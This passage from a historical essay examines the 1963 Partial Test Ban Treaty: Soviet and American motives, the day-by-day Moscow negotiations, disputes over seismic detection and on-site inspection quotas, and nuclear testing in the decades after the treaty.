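The quarrel between the Soviet Union and China fits the timing of the East Berlin offer better. China was working on a bomb and rejected Khrushchev's policy of coexistence with the West. In July 1963 Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow, attacking Soviet policy in talks between the two Communist parties, while Harriman was there negotiating the treaty. In a report of 18 July, since published by the State Department, Harriman theorized that Khrushchev's first concern was his struggle with the Chinese for leadership of the Communist movement. He thought Khrushchev would persuade as many countries as possible to sign the test ban, which China would not join, and so isolate China on an issue that poorer countries felt strongly about.

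Harriman formed this theory three days into the talks. He had reason to look for it, because Kennedy had told him to find out whether the Soviets might act jointly with the United States against the Chinese nuclear programme. Khrushchev did not respond to Harriman's hints, and according to Burr and Montford he argued that the Chinese would be "more restrained" once they had the bomb. Earlier that year, the quarrel with China had pushed Khrushchev away from a treaty. At the White House meeting in April, Thompson called a newly published Soviet letter to the Chinese ominous, because Khrushchev used it to stress the struggle against American imperialism. A deal with Washington would have hurt Khrushchev while he still hoped to reconcile with Beijing, or at least to compete with it in militancy, but a treaty that China refused to sign became useful once he gave up that hope. This change probably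 took place between April and July, though the evidence for it is circumstantial.

China also mattered to Kennedy. Burr and Montford call it central to his pursuit of a test ban, and his advisers considered joint military action with the Soviet Union if China ignored a treaty. Historians disagree about whether he also meant to drive the two Communist powers apart. Gordon Chang argued that the administration had pursued this aim from the start and that the test ban was its culmination, but later scholars revised that account (Wang 2020). Either way, the American interest in stopping a Chinese bomb predates the Cuban crisis and cannot explain why the Soviet position changed.

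Soviet leaders had a similar worry about West Germany. The United States was proposing a NATO nuclear force at sea that would include West European allies, and Moscow feared that it would bring West Germany closer to having nuclear weapons. The Soviet government protested formally on 8 April 1963, and Khrushchev raised the issue again on 30 April in his reply to Kennedy. A test ban that West Germany signed would make it harder for the country to build its own bomb. State Department analysts had suggested as early as 1958 that Moscow saw a test ban as a way to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons without giving up much itself, and also as protection against Chinese requests for them. The NATO plan made this motive more pressing in the spring of 1963, but Khrushchev had already had the motive for years and had still held out for better terms.

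Protest over fallout explains what the treaty covered better than it explains when the parties signed it. People had been protesting since 1954, through several failed negotiations. But when talks on a comprehensive ban stalled, a ban on the tests that spread the most radioactive dust still addressed the public's main complaint. Kennedy had made this point in October 1962, when he told Khrushchev that such a treaty would be a great step forward even if it didn't cover underground tests.

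Both countries had also just finished very large test series, which made it easier to stop. Khrushchev wrote in September 1962 that there had been enough explosions "both for us and for you", although his own series was still running. According to the Pentagon account, the United States could not have been ready for another atmospheric series until the summer of 1964, so Kennedy's promise at American University restricted him little for about a year. He made it partly because he expected the Soviets to start testing again soon, so American officials did not assume in June that Moscow had all the data it wanted.

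### What a counterfactual would need

A historian who argues that the crisis was necessary for the treaty has to say what would have happened in 1963 without it. The test-ban correspondence suggests that negotiators might have found a compromise over the underground pause. They were due to meet again in Geneva on 12 November 1962, with a target date seven weeks away. If they would have reached a deal, the crisis delayed the treaty. But the talks might also have failed without the crisis, as they did in 1960, when a spy plane incident ended negotiations that had been close to a deal that spring.

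Another part of Khrushchev's September letter suggests that the crisis did help. He told Kennedy that he had put the German question "on ice" until after the American elections in November and then meant to reopen it. He still wanted British, French and American troops out of West Berlin. Without the Cuban crisis, he might have spent that winter repeating his earlier threats to get this. The Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing during the last Berlin crisis, in 1961. The Cuban crisis may have helped the test ban mainly by discrediting Khrushchev's threats before he could use them over Berlin again.

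To choose between these versions, we would need evidence of what Khrushchev told his colleagues between 24 April, when he received the joint letter, and 2 July. If he defended the partial ban to them as a move against Beijing, or as the best deal left after the inspection talks had failed, the treaty could plausibly have happened without Cuba. If he defended it as proof that his retreat had brought results, Fursenko and Naftali would be more convincing. Harriman's telegrams cannot settle the question, because they record only what Khrushchev was willing to tell an American.

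## How did the Moscow talks finish in eleven days?

On the first afternoon of the talks, 15 July 1963, Khrushchev and the Western envoys agreed on the main terms of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which would ban nuclear tests in three environments without requiring inspections. The negotiators spent most of the next ten days on five disputes, several of which had more to do with Germany, China and France than with nuclear testing.

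### The delegations and their instructions

Harriman left Washington on 11 July with a party of nine. It included Adrian Fisher, deputy head of the US disarmament agency; Carl Kaysen from the White House staff; John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer; and two scientists. It did not include a military officer. According to the Office of the Historian, Kennedy had told Harriman to seek the most comprehensive ban he could get and, since a full ban was unlikely, to fall back on one covering three environments. Kennedy also wanted him to stress that a test ban would help stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and to explore Soviet views on nuclear-free zones and on keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit.

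Britain was formally an equal party to the talks but had agreed not to act independently. Harriman (1963), in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, reported that Macmillan would instruct Hailsham to support the American position on any disputed point. On a three-environment ban, Hailsham had orders to accept whatever the Americans and Soviets agreed.

At the first working session, on 16 July, Gromyko brought ten advisers, Harriman six and Hailsham five. The drafting committee was smaller, with six Soviet members, three Americans and one Briton, according to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. On most days the committee met in the morning or at noon, and the three principals considered its work that afternoon.

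Officials marked the mission's cables "Ban", which restricted who could see them, and few people discussed them with Kennedy. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18* lists Rusk, Ball, Thompson, the disarmament agency's director William Foster, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and a note-taker as present. The CIA director, John McCone, and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, joined some later discussions. None of the Joint Chiefs appears in the records of these meetings.

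This small group could answer Harriman overnight. Gromyko read out a new withdrawal clause at a session that began at 4:30 p.m. on 18 July, and Harriman had Washington's reply by 3 p.m. the next day. When Kennedy left for his family's home in Hyannis Port, Massachusetts, the State Department forwarded the reports there.

| July 1963 | In Moscow | In Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Khrushchev sees both delegations for over three hours and rules out inspections | |
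| 16 | Gromyko accepts much of the Western draft but objects to two articles | State Department approves a trade between the two articles |
| 17 | Drafting committee nearly finishes Article I; Harriman offers the trade | State Department asks Harriman to save part of the article on peaceful explosions |
| 18 | Gromyko presents a withdrawal clause and demands a non-aggression pact | Kennedy and his advisers discuss the clause |
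| 19 | Harriman hints that talks could fail over withdrawal | State Department tells Harriman to hold firm |
| 20 | Negotiators work on wording | |
| 21 | Harriman talks to Khrushchev about peaceful explosions | Senior officials plan for Congress |
| 22 | Negotiators settle the withdrawal and amendment clauses | McCone sounds out a senator |
| 23 | Gromyko stops linking the pact to the treaty | Officials worry about a phrase in Article I |
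| 24 | Gromyko objects to Taiwan joining; Americans ask for more time | Kennedy and his advisers discuss the phrase again |
| 25 | Negotiators settle accession and initial the treaty | Bundy clears the last point by telephone |

### The non-aggression pact

On 15 July, Khrushchev handed over a draft non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact along with his test ban draft. Harriman reported that Khrushchev conceded the pact would achieve little in practice but said it would bring "great moral satisfaction". Harriman and Hailsham had no authority to negotiate for NATO's thirteen other members. West Germany also feared that a pact that East Germany signed would amount to recognising that state, though Khrushchev thought lawyers could find wording to avoid this.

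That evening Harriman told Washington that Khrushchev seemed ready to sign a test ban without the pact. By 17 July Harriman was less sure. He had asked for a clause protecting Western access to West Berlin, which lay inside East Germany, and Gromyko had flatly refused to mix the two subjects. Harriman warned in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that the Soviets might hold up the test ban to get the pact. The next day Gromyko said the governments should sign both at once, according to the State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*.

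Kennedy's advisers decided to wait. One of them said on 18 July that the delegation had "pact fever" and needed slowing down. Bundy reported that everyone present believed the Soviets wanted a test ban and would accept American terms if the United States held out.

On 23 July Gromyko met Harriman and Hailsham privately and asked whether their governments would go on discussing a non-aggression pact. They said yes. Harriman reported in *Telegram 295 from Moscow, July 23* that Gromyko then agreed not to make signing the test ban depend on signing the pact. In return, Gromyko asked for a more positive paragraph about the pact in the closing communiqué. Harriman felt the Americans owed him this. But according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* for that day, Kennedy approved a telegram telling Harriman to insist on wording that did not commit the United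 States to achieving a pact.

In the communiqué, published by the American Presidency Project as *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963), the three governments promised to consult their allies "about continuing discussions on this question with the purpose of achieving agreement". The Soviets got agreement on a non-aggression pact named as the aim, but the Western governments promised only to consult. The alliances never concluded the pact.

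Harriman explained on 18 July, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, why he would play down one of his own subjects, an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons. Khrushchev and Gromyko had brushed it aside, and he thought they would probably bring up NATO's planned nuclear force if he pressed it.

### Withdrawal and peaceful explosions

Gromyko objected to the Western articles on peaceful explosions and withdrawal, so Harriman planned to give up the first to save the second, and the State Department approved on 16 July. The next day Harriman told Gromyko that a withdrawal clause was "absolutely essential" and that without one the Senate might reject the treaty. The Office of the Historian's summary dates the settlement to 17 July, but Harriman reported that night that the deal was not yet closed. The two sides argued over the wording until 22 July.

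They disagreed about what would entitle a country to leave. Harriman suggested calling the article a "duration clause" and opening it with the expectation that the treaty would last indefinitely. Harriman and Fisher reported that his text allowed withdrawal only if another party broke the treaty or an outside state did something the treaty prohibited. The party leaving would have to consult the others and give at least 60 days' notice, within four months of the event. Gromyko thought this was the old Western position in new words. Gromyko's version of 18 July allowed a state to leave because of "extraordinary circumstances", which it did not define.

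Ball doubted that the Senate would approve the Soviet withdrawal clause, and noted that the Soviet Union had used roughly the same justification when it resumed testing in 1961. On 19 July Harriman asked for an explicit reference to nuclear explosions. When Gromyko objected, Harriman hinted that the talks could fail over it. Gromyko complained that he was being told to accept a position or have no agreement. The State Department advised Harriman to "sit tight" because the Soviet clause would let any party cancel the treaty for any reason.

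By Sunday 21 July, McCone was telling colleagues he could accept a clause tied to the treaty's content. The next day, according to the State Department, Harriman found he could settle the remaining differences by changing only the English translation. "Contents" became "subject matter", and "extraordinary circumstances" became "extraordinary events". The clause does not mention nuclear explosions, so Harriman got less than he had demanded on the 19th, but it was broad enough to cover French or Chinese tests.

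Harriman also made sure that the question of peaceful nuclear explosions could be reopened later. When he raised it with Khrushchev on 21 July, Khrushchev talked of digging canals and reversing the flow of a river. The Americans had a new canal across Panama in mind. On 22 July Gromyko agreed that any party could propose an amendment to allow such projects, though he did not promise to support one.

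With the article on peaceful explosions gone, Article I covered such explosions with the phrase "any other nuclear explosion". On 23 July Kennedy's advisers began to worry that opponents would say this phrase banned the use of nuclear weapons in war. Rusk and the presidential adviser Theodore Sorensen thought the objection too far-fetched to mention to the Soviets, but Ball insisted on dealing with it. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* for 24 July records McNamara's view that better wording would be worth a two-day delay.

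Harriman's delegation had already considered the problem that the treaty could be read as limiting the use of weapons in self-defence, and had found no better wording. Kennedy had let Harriman decide whether to raise it, and he chose not to. The State Department then told him to mention it casually, because Rusk's first meetings with Senate committees had shown that senators would examine every ambiguity. On 25 July Harriman told Gromyko that the treaty did not limit the use of weapons in self-defence. Gromyko "looked baffled" and said that the treaty was about tests.

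### France, China and governments that one side did not recognise

Khrushchev had agreed to leave France out of the text, but his government reserved the right to reconsider its position if the French went on testing. Harriman said the Americans felt the same about China. Gromyko rejected the comparison because France already had nuclear weapons. On 22 July he said the Soviet government might issue a formal statement about France. The State Department told Harriman to warn Gromyko that, if it did, the United States would make a similar statement about China.

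Kennedy tried to win over the French president, Charles de Gaulle, with a letter that mentioned possible American nuclear help. De Gaulle rejected the treaty at a press conference on 29 July, but the negotiators had already initialled it, having agreed only that Britain and the United States would try to persuade him. Similarly, Kennedy would not leave the treaty over China's refusal to sign, but he would reconsider if a Chinese test looked imminent.

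The last dispute nearly added another day to the talks. The treaty was open to all states, but the Soviet Union did not recognise Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan, and the United States did not recognise Communist China or East Germany. Three governments would hold the treaty's papers, so the negotiators had to decide what would happen if one of them refused to accept another government's ratification.

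On the morning of 25 July Harriman sent Gromyko a letter giving the American interpretation, and Gromyko replied with one rejecting any ratification by Chiang. Harriman said such a letter would make his position impossible in the Senate, where Chiang had strong supporters. He reported in *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25* that both men took their letters back and worked out an oral understanding. A government could deposit its papers with whichever original party recognised it, the others could refuse them, and nobody would publicly dispute what another had done. Hailsham, who had not seen the American letter before Harriman delivered it, said he was angry and wanted nothing to do with any letters or drafts.

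Kaysen then described these terms to Bundy over a bad telephone line. The State Department's *Telephone Conversation between Bundy and Kaysen, July 25* shows that Bundy repeated them back, asked Kaysen to hold, and returned with approval. Kohler's *Telegram 347 from Moscow, July 26* records that the delegations had the formal texts at 7:15 p.m.

### How much the small teams helped

The small teams and quick replies probably saved days or weeks. The withdrawal clause changed at least four times between 17 and 22 July, and if each reply had taken several days, that clause alone could have taken most of a month. Harriman could also make concessions knowing that Kennedy would support them. Khrushchev had told the delegations to bring him anything they could not settle with Gromyko, so neither side needed to refer a problem to a larger conference.

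Western negotiators in Geneva had worked for years without reaching a treaty, but in Moscow Khrushchev removed their main obstacle in one afternoon. Harriman and Hailsham had each brought two scientists and suggested that the scientists meet Soviet experts on underground tests. Khrushchev saved time by declining, since the treaty would not cover such tests.

Haste also caused some of the problems late in the talks. Harriman told Gromyko that he would normally have discussed the accession letter with him before sending it, but had expected to initial the treaty that day. On 23 July, he had hoped to initial it the next day.

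### The Joint Chiefs and the Senate

Kennedy left the argument with his own military until after the talks. On 16 July, McNamara received a paper on the Joint Chiefs' views, according to the State Department's *July 1963*. Two days later Kennedy asked for a list of the treaty's military disadvantages so that he could answer critics, but officials at his meeting rejected a suggestion to bring the Chiefs together with the other senior officials. The Pentagon had also been brought in late on the 1962 draft. James Goodby, one of the two main drafters, told ADST that it went through five versions with the British before the Defense Department saw it.

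On 21 July McNamara proposed a study of whether the ban was in the American interest. McCone replied that the government had already decided. He warned that news of the study would leak and make the administration look as if it were checking the merits of an idea it had long since endorsed. McNamara withdrew the proposal, according to McCone's *Memorandum for the Record* (State Department, 1963). McCone expected the Chiefs and some weapons scientists to protest, but thought the public and Congress would have little patience with them.

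Kennedy still needed the Joint Chiefs' support in the Senate hearings. Rusk and Harriman assured them that the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war and that it allowed experiments with peaceful underground explosions. The State Department's *August 1963* lists a 12 August statement in which the Chiefs noted their concerns but supported ratification. Burr and Montford write that the Chiefs' approval depended on White House commitments about nuclear testing and better monitoring of the treaty.

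These conditions, which became known as the safeguards, called for a vigorous programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better means of detecting violations. The safeguards committed the American government to carrying out the underground tests that the treaty only allowed. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing a series with higher yields that August.

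The Soviets may have expected the United States to hold back on underground testing. The Pentagon account of 21 August, published by the State Department, describes a possible tacit understanding that the United States would not go ahead with underground tests unless it decided the Soviets had overdone theirs. Its author had one record in which Thompson had already told the Soviets this, and another in which it was only something American officials could say. He thought Moscow must regard the safeguards as a "low blow". If Thompson did make the offer, the United States won the Chiefs' support by giving up a limit on testing that it had at least hinted at to the Soviets.

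Kennedy worked to win Senate support throughout, because the treaty needed a two-thirds majority. During the talks he agreed to see one senator and telephone another, and he later sent several to Moscow for the signing. The limited ban also gave opponents less to attack. Rusk reported that some senators were disappointed because they had been preparing to fight a comprehensive treaty and its inspections. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80–19, well above two-thirds, and it took effect on 10 October.

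Kennedy would probably have had to concede nearly as much for the Chiefs' support if he had consulted them before Harriman left. They already wanted to keep testing in every environment, and they could have asked for the same commitments in June and perhaps delayed the mission. Once Kennedy had a signed and popular treaty, the Chiefs had more trouble opposing it outright, but he also had more to lose if they did. They gave up atmospheric tests and got a promise of underground ones. Burr and Montford say the treaty helped make underground testing routine.

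## Why did the fast agreements avoid inspections?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed no inspectors because it left out underground tests. By March 1963 the two sides were only four or five inspections a year apart on a comprehensive ban. They still failed to agree, partly because nobody could prove from abroad that a small tremor was a bomb, and partly because Khrushchev feared what inspectors would see.

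### Detecting a test from outside

A nuclear explosion in the air can be detected by its pressure wave, radio pulse and radioactive debris. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, the scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 agreed that listening posts could pick up the pressure wave from a one-kiloton explosion at heights of up to 30 kilometres. Meteors and volcanoes make similar waves, and lightning can resemble the radio pulse, so the debris was the best proof. Ground stations could collect it within 5 to 20 days, and an aircraft could do so within two to five days if its crew knew roughly where to look. Under the oceans, instruments could detect even small explosions 10,000 kilometres away.

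By 1961 the United States had its own detection network around the Soviet Union. That March, a panel of experts reported in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* that the network had a 60 to 90 per cent chance of detecting and identifying an explosion of five kilotons or more on the ground or in the lower atmosphere. A country might get away with one such test, but if the chance of detection was independent for each test, even the 60 per cent figure would leave only about one chance in sixteen of getting away with three.

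Tests in space were harder to detect. The Geneva experts discussed satellites that would sense radiation from distant explosions, but did not recommend a system because nobody had enough experience with tests at high altitudes. In March 1963 Senator Thomas Dodd, an opponent of the proposed comprehensive treaty, still said that the United States could not detect a test of any size in outer space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), which reprinted Dodd's letter, reported that ground instruments had become better at detecting high-altitude explosions. But according to Burr and Montford, American officials were still planning the detection satellites two weeks after the treaty was signed.

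Underground tests posed a different problem because the earth trapped the debris and muffled other signals, so only seismic waves reached distant instruments. The American network could detect almost all underground explosions of ten kilotons or more but could not identify them as explosions, according to an Eisenhower-era report in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*.

Seismologists relied mainly on the first movement of the ground to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so every station should first record a push away from the source. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and some stations first record a pull towards the source. A clear pull therefore showed that a tremor was natural. But in small tremors background noise often hid the first movement, and even if every clear reading showed a push, the tremor could still have been an earthquake.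 According to the *Memorandum from Brown to McNamara, March 20* (1962), American and British experts saw no prospect of identifying an explosion by seismic means alone.

An inspection could supply the missing proof, but it would be hard. Scoville describes a team searching the suspect area for fresh tunnels, mine shafts or signs of supplies. If the team found a likely spot, it might still have to drill hundreds of feet to get a radioactive sample.

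### A mistake about Soviet earthquakes

For several years, American officials overestimated how hard it was to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. In late 1958 the Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear tests studied new data from Hardtack II, a series of American underground explosions. It concluded that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought, and that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests. Eisenhower's science advisers announced the main findings on 5 January 1959. The Soviet delegation in Geneva called the announcement a diversion and refused to reopen the technical questions.

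The Soviets were right to challenge the numbers. Burr and Montford report that the Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, and that secrecy delayed the correction for years. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, relied on the uncorrected estimate when he told the president that the United States would have to inspect about 1,715 tremors a year to have a real chance of catching a series of tests below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests" and, in the following months, began to favour a more limited agreement.

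Kistiakowsky also worried that an underground test could be muffled, a problem that did not depend on the earthquake count. Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, had calculated that a bomb set off in a huge underground cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less. In theory, a 100-kiloton test could look like one of half a kiloton. Another panel estimated that hiding even a ten-kiloton test would take a cavity of about a million cubic metres, and some officials doubted that anyone could dig one.

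Vela, an American research programme on test detection, revealed the error in the earthquake figures in 1962. By March 1963 its scientists were telling Congress that those figures had been two or three times too high. When Dean arrived in Geneva in July 1962, he said that the findings might make international stations inside the Soviet Union unnecessary. The same day, according to the State Department, his superiors told him that Washington had not decided to drop the stations or reduce the number of inspections. The Soviets argued that the new data made both the stations and the inspections unnecessary.

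The mistake probably did lasting harm to Soviet trust, but it did not make a treaty impossible. The two sides came closest to agreement in the spring of 1960, while American officials still believed the inflated figures.

### From twenty inspections to seven

In June 1959 senior American officials discussed a hundred inspections a year, and McCone, who then ran the Atomic Energy Commission, thought even that was not quite enough. By May 1960 they had settled on about twenty, based on inspecting one in five of the unidentified tremors above magnitude 4.75, which they equated with an explosion of roughly 20 kilotons. In July the Soviet Union offered three.

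In 1961 the Western side said it could accept as few as twelve inspections. Late that year the Soviet Union withdrew its own offer and insisted on national technical means alone. By the autumn of 1962 the United States was asking for eight to ten inspections. In December Khrushchev again offered two or three, saying he was responding to an American hint. According to him, Dean had told Kuznetsov on 30 October that two to four would be enough.

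Dean denied suggesting two or three inspections. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, he recalled that Kuznetsov had asked about that number. Kennedy told Khrushchev that the only number Dean had mentioned was between eight and ten. No American record of the conversation exists, though Dean's interpreter supported his account. If Khrushchev believed he had accepted an American figure, the demand for more inspections would have looked to him like a broken promise.

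American, Soviet and later British diplomats met ten times in January 1963 to try to settle the dispute over inspections. Kennedy had privately authorised Foster to accept five, but the Soviets would not go above three. On 31 January the Soviets ended the talks and said they would return to the committee in Geneva. The State Department suspected they hoped other countries there would press the Americans to give way.

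The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. They had to decide how large an area a team could search, who would choose the site and whether the host could obstruct the visit. Foster said a quota would be "futile" if other rules could block the inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. They also disagreed about the number of unmanned seismic stations, known as "black boxes", which Khrushchev had offered in September. The Soviets offered three on their territory, and the Americans wanted seven to ten. Burr and Montford think these disagreements would have prevented a treaty even if the negotiators had agreed on the number of inspections.

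Kennedy's advisers discussed the number of inspections again on 18 February. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), McNamara estimated about 60 suspicious tremors a year and thought six, or perhaps eight to ten, inspections would be enough to rule out a significant test. Thompson said the Soviets would never go above five. Washington soon lowered its public figure to seven. On 6 March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection to his offer.

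American critics attacked the figure of seven as either too low or too high. Dodd called the proposed system "a hollow shell" and argued that methods of hiding tests had improved faster than methods of detecting them. *Towards a Test Ban*, an article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, argued that better seismology had made the insistence on inspections look unwarranted.

### What a few inspections could catch

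A simple calculation shows why the number of inspections mattered. Suppose instruments record 100 unidentified tremors in a year, three of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose at random which sites to visit. With seven inspections, the chance of missing the first test is 93 in 100. If they miss it, the chance of missing the second is 92 in 99, and if they miss both, the chance of missing the third is 91 in 98. Multiplying these gives about an 80 per cent chance of missing all three, so the inspectors have only a 20 per cent chance of visiting at least one test site. Twenty inspections raise that chance to 49 per cent, and three lower it to 9 per cent.

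The table repeats the calculation for two smaller numbers of tremors, again with three secret tests among them. The figure of 75 is the American estimate, in early 1963, of the number of Soviet tremors above magnitude 4.0, which is equivalent to an explosion of two or three kilotons. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, estimated in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* that 100 well-placed black boxes could reduce that number to about 20.

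| Inspections a year | 100 unidentified tremors | 75 unidentified tremors | 20 unidentified tremors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Western proposal, 1960) | 49% | 61% | 100% |
| 10 (top of US range, January 1963) | 27% | 35% | 89% |
| 7 (US proposal, early 1963) | 20% | 26% | 75% |
| 5 (Kennedy's private limit) | 14% | 19% | 60% |
| 3 (top of Soviet offer) | 9% | 12% | 40% |

Better instruments could therefore help more than extra inspections. Three inspections among 20 ambiguous tremors would catch a violation more often than ten among 75. But Wiesner pointed out that the Soviets could install the boxes in a way that distorted the signals, so somebody would have to inspect the boxes too. He calculated that if the Soviets had tampered with one box in ten, ten random checks would have about a two-in-three chance of discovering it in the first year. He advised against proposing the network because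 checking all the boxes could require more access to the Soviet Union than inspecting the tremors would.

Real inspectors would have had better odds than random selection gives, because they could have ruled out tremors under deep water and used intelligence to pick the most suspicious of the rest. But the table also assumes that a team sent to the right place always finds the evidence. In 1959 Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation in Geneva, had called the probability of a successful inspection "very small". A government deciding whether to cheat would also have had to consider the consequences of being caught, and for some even a 20 per cent chance of exposure might have been too high.

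Wiesner thought ten inspections or possibly fewer would be acceptable, but could not imagine fewer than three being reasonable with any detection system. Three was also the most Khrushchev would offer. Because the science was so uncertain, the choice between three and seven depended heavily on how much risk the Senate would tolerate.

### Monitoring and exposure

Coe and Vaynman turn their argument about inspections into a mathematical model. One state could arm in secret, and another offers it a better settlement in return for restraint. If monitoring relies only on outside intelligence, the first state will keep its promise when

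δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what a state can expect to lose by cheating. S is the total value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most the second state can offer as a reward. The expression in square brackets is the chance of losing that reward after one round of secret work. This happens if the work succeeds and becomes obvious, with probability λ, or if it fails but the other side detects it, with probability τ. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, k is the cost of the work, and δ reduces the value of anything that comes later.

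When satellites or seismometers can detect violations well enough, states can reach an agreement without inspectors. Otherwise they need inspections, which also expose the inspected state. The more the inspectors learn, the more tempted their government is to break the deal and exploit what they found.

Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." He had reason to suspect the inspectors' motives, since Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. The KGB had also caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who gave the West secrets about Soviet strategic forces, a few months before the talks of early 1963.

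The theory explains the Soviets' resistance to inspectors better than their refusal to allow more than three inspections a year. Five visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors would not obviously have revealed much more than three, especially with Soviet pilots flying the inspectors there. Khrushchev may simply have refused to raise an offer he thought the Americans had already accepted.

Inspections were also missing from most of the slower Cold War agreements. Coe and Vaynman find that most of these agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. A proposed freeze on missiles and bombers failed in 1964, but similar talks led to the SALT I agreements of 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. The main exception was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles that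 both sides could move around at night. In talks between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its factories. Negotiators later agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory gate that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Arguments over verification delayed the treaty after the two sides had settled its other terms.

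In the quick deals, the two sides avoided negotiating over access to each other's territory. Leaders could do without that access if they could see enough from outside or if they thought cheating would bring little advantage. Each side could check the ban on tests in the air and the sea on its own, but not every quick deal was limited to what each side could check alone. The United States accepted the ban on tests in space before it had the satellites to monitor it, and the 1991 pledges came with no means of verification.

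Because the treaty allowed underground tests, governments had less reason to test weapons secretly in space. McNamara had made a similar point in July 1962, when he told Kennedy that a ban limited to the atmosphere would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better technology does not always ease the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, because the same sensors can improve spying as well as monitoring. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, applies that trade-off to checking limits on AI.

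### Underground tests after 1963

The treaty moved most testing underground without slowing it much. The New American's *Trump Orders Immediate Start of Nuclear Weapons Testing* gives a total of 1,054 American tests between 1945 and 1992. The United States had carried out nearly 200 by September 1961, and the United States and the Soviet Union together carried out a little over 200 in 1961 and 1962, so well over half of the American tests must have come after the treaty. France and China never signed, and both tested in the atmosphere after 1963. Burr and Montford count 50 such French tests in the South Pacific from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, and 23 Chinese ones between 1964 and 1980.

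The ban still protected people from much fallout. Burr and Montford cite a tentative 2001 U.S. government study, which found that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. A comprehensive ban would have prevented the same fallout and also slowed weapons development, but in July 1963 the choice was between a partial ban and continued talks about inspections.

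Governments took another 33 years to adopt a comprehensive test ban treaty. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva failed to reach the required unanimous agreement in August 1996, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. President Clinton signed it two weeks later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It can take effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China have not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

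Governments left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty partly because seismology was weak, but also because many American officials wanted to keep conducting them. Weak seismology cannot be the whole reason, since better detection did not settle the later dispute over banning all tests. By the early 2000s, instruments could detect tests above one kiloton in any environment with high probability, yet Senate Republicans had already blocked the comprehensive treaty, which would have banned underground tests too.

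The major powers have nevertheless stopped testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. That restraint came into doubt on 30 October 2025, when President Donald Trump said the United States would resume testing because other countries were doing it. The United States then voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the test ban, according to the Institute of Strategic Studies Islamabad's *Resumption of Nuclear Testing in the Era of Strategic Uncertainty*. On 2 November, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would involve "non-critical explosions", without a nuclear blast, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). President Vladimir Putin ordered the Russian military to draw up options for testing, but his spokesman said Russia would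 test only if the United States did, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests*.

In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, went further than Wright and said the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests to match secret explosions by China and Russia (AFP, *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*, 2026). Both countries deny conducting them. The dispute resembles the one in 1963, but the explosions at issue are much smaller, and the comprehensive treaty's on-site inspections are unavailable until the treaty enters into force.

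The United States would need 24 to 36 months after a presidential decision to fully resume underground testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. At the end of August 2026, the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was still urging governments not to resume testing, warning that one country's test could prompt others to test too (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

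## Why was the 1963 hotline agreed so easily?

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the hotline in about eleven weeks in the spring of 1963, while they were still deadlocked over test-ban inspections. They had it working ten weeks after they signed. Both leaders had liked the idea before the missile crisis, and neither had to give up anything important to get it.

### The idea before Cuba

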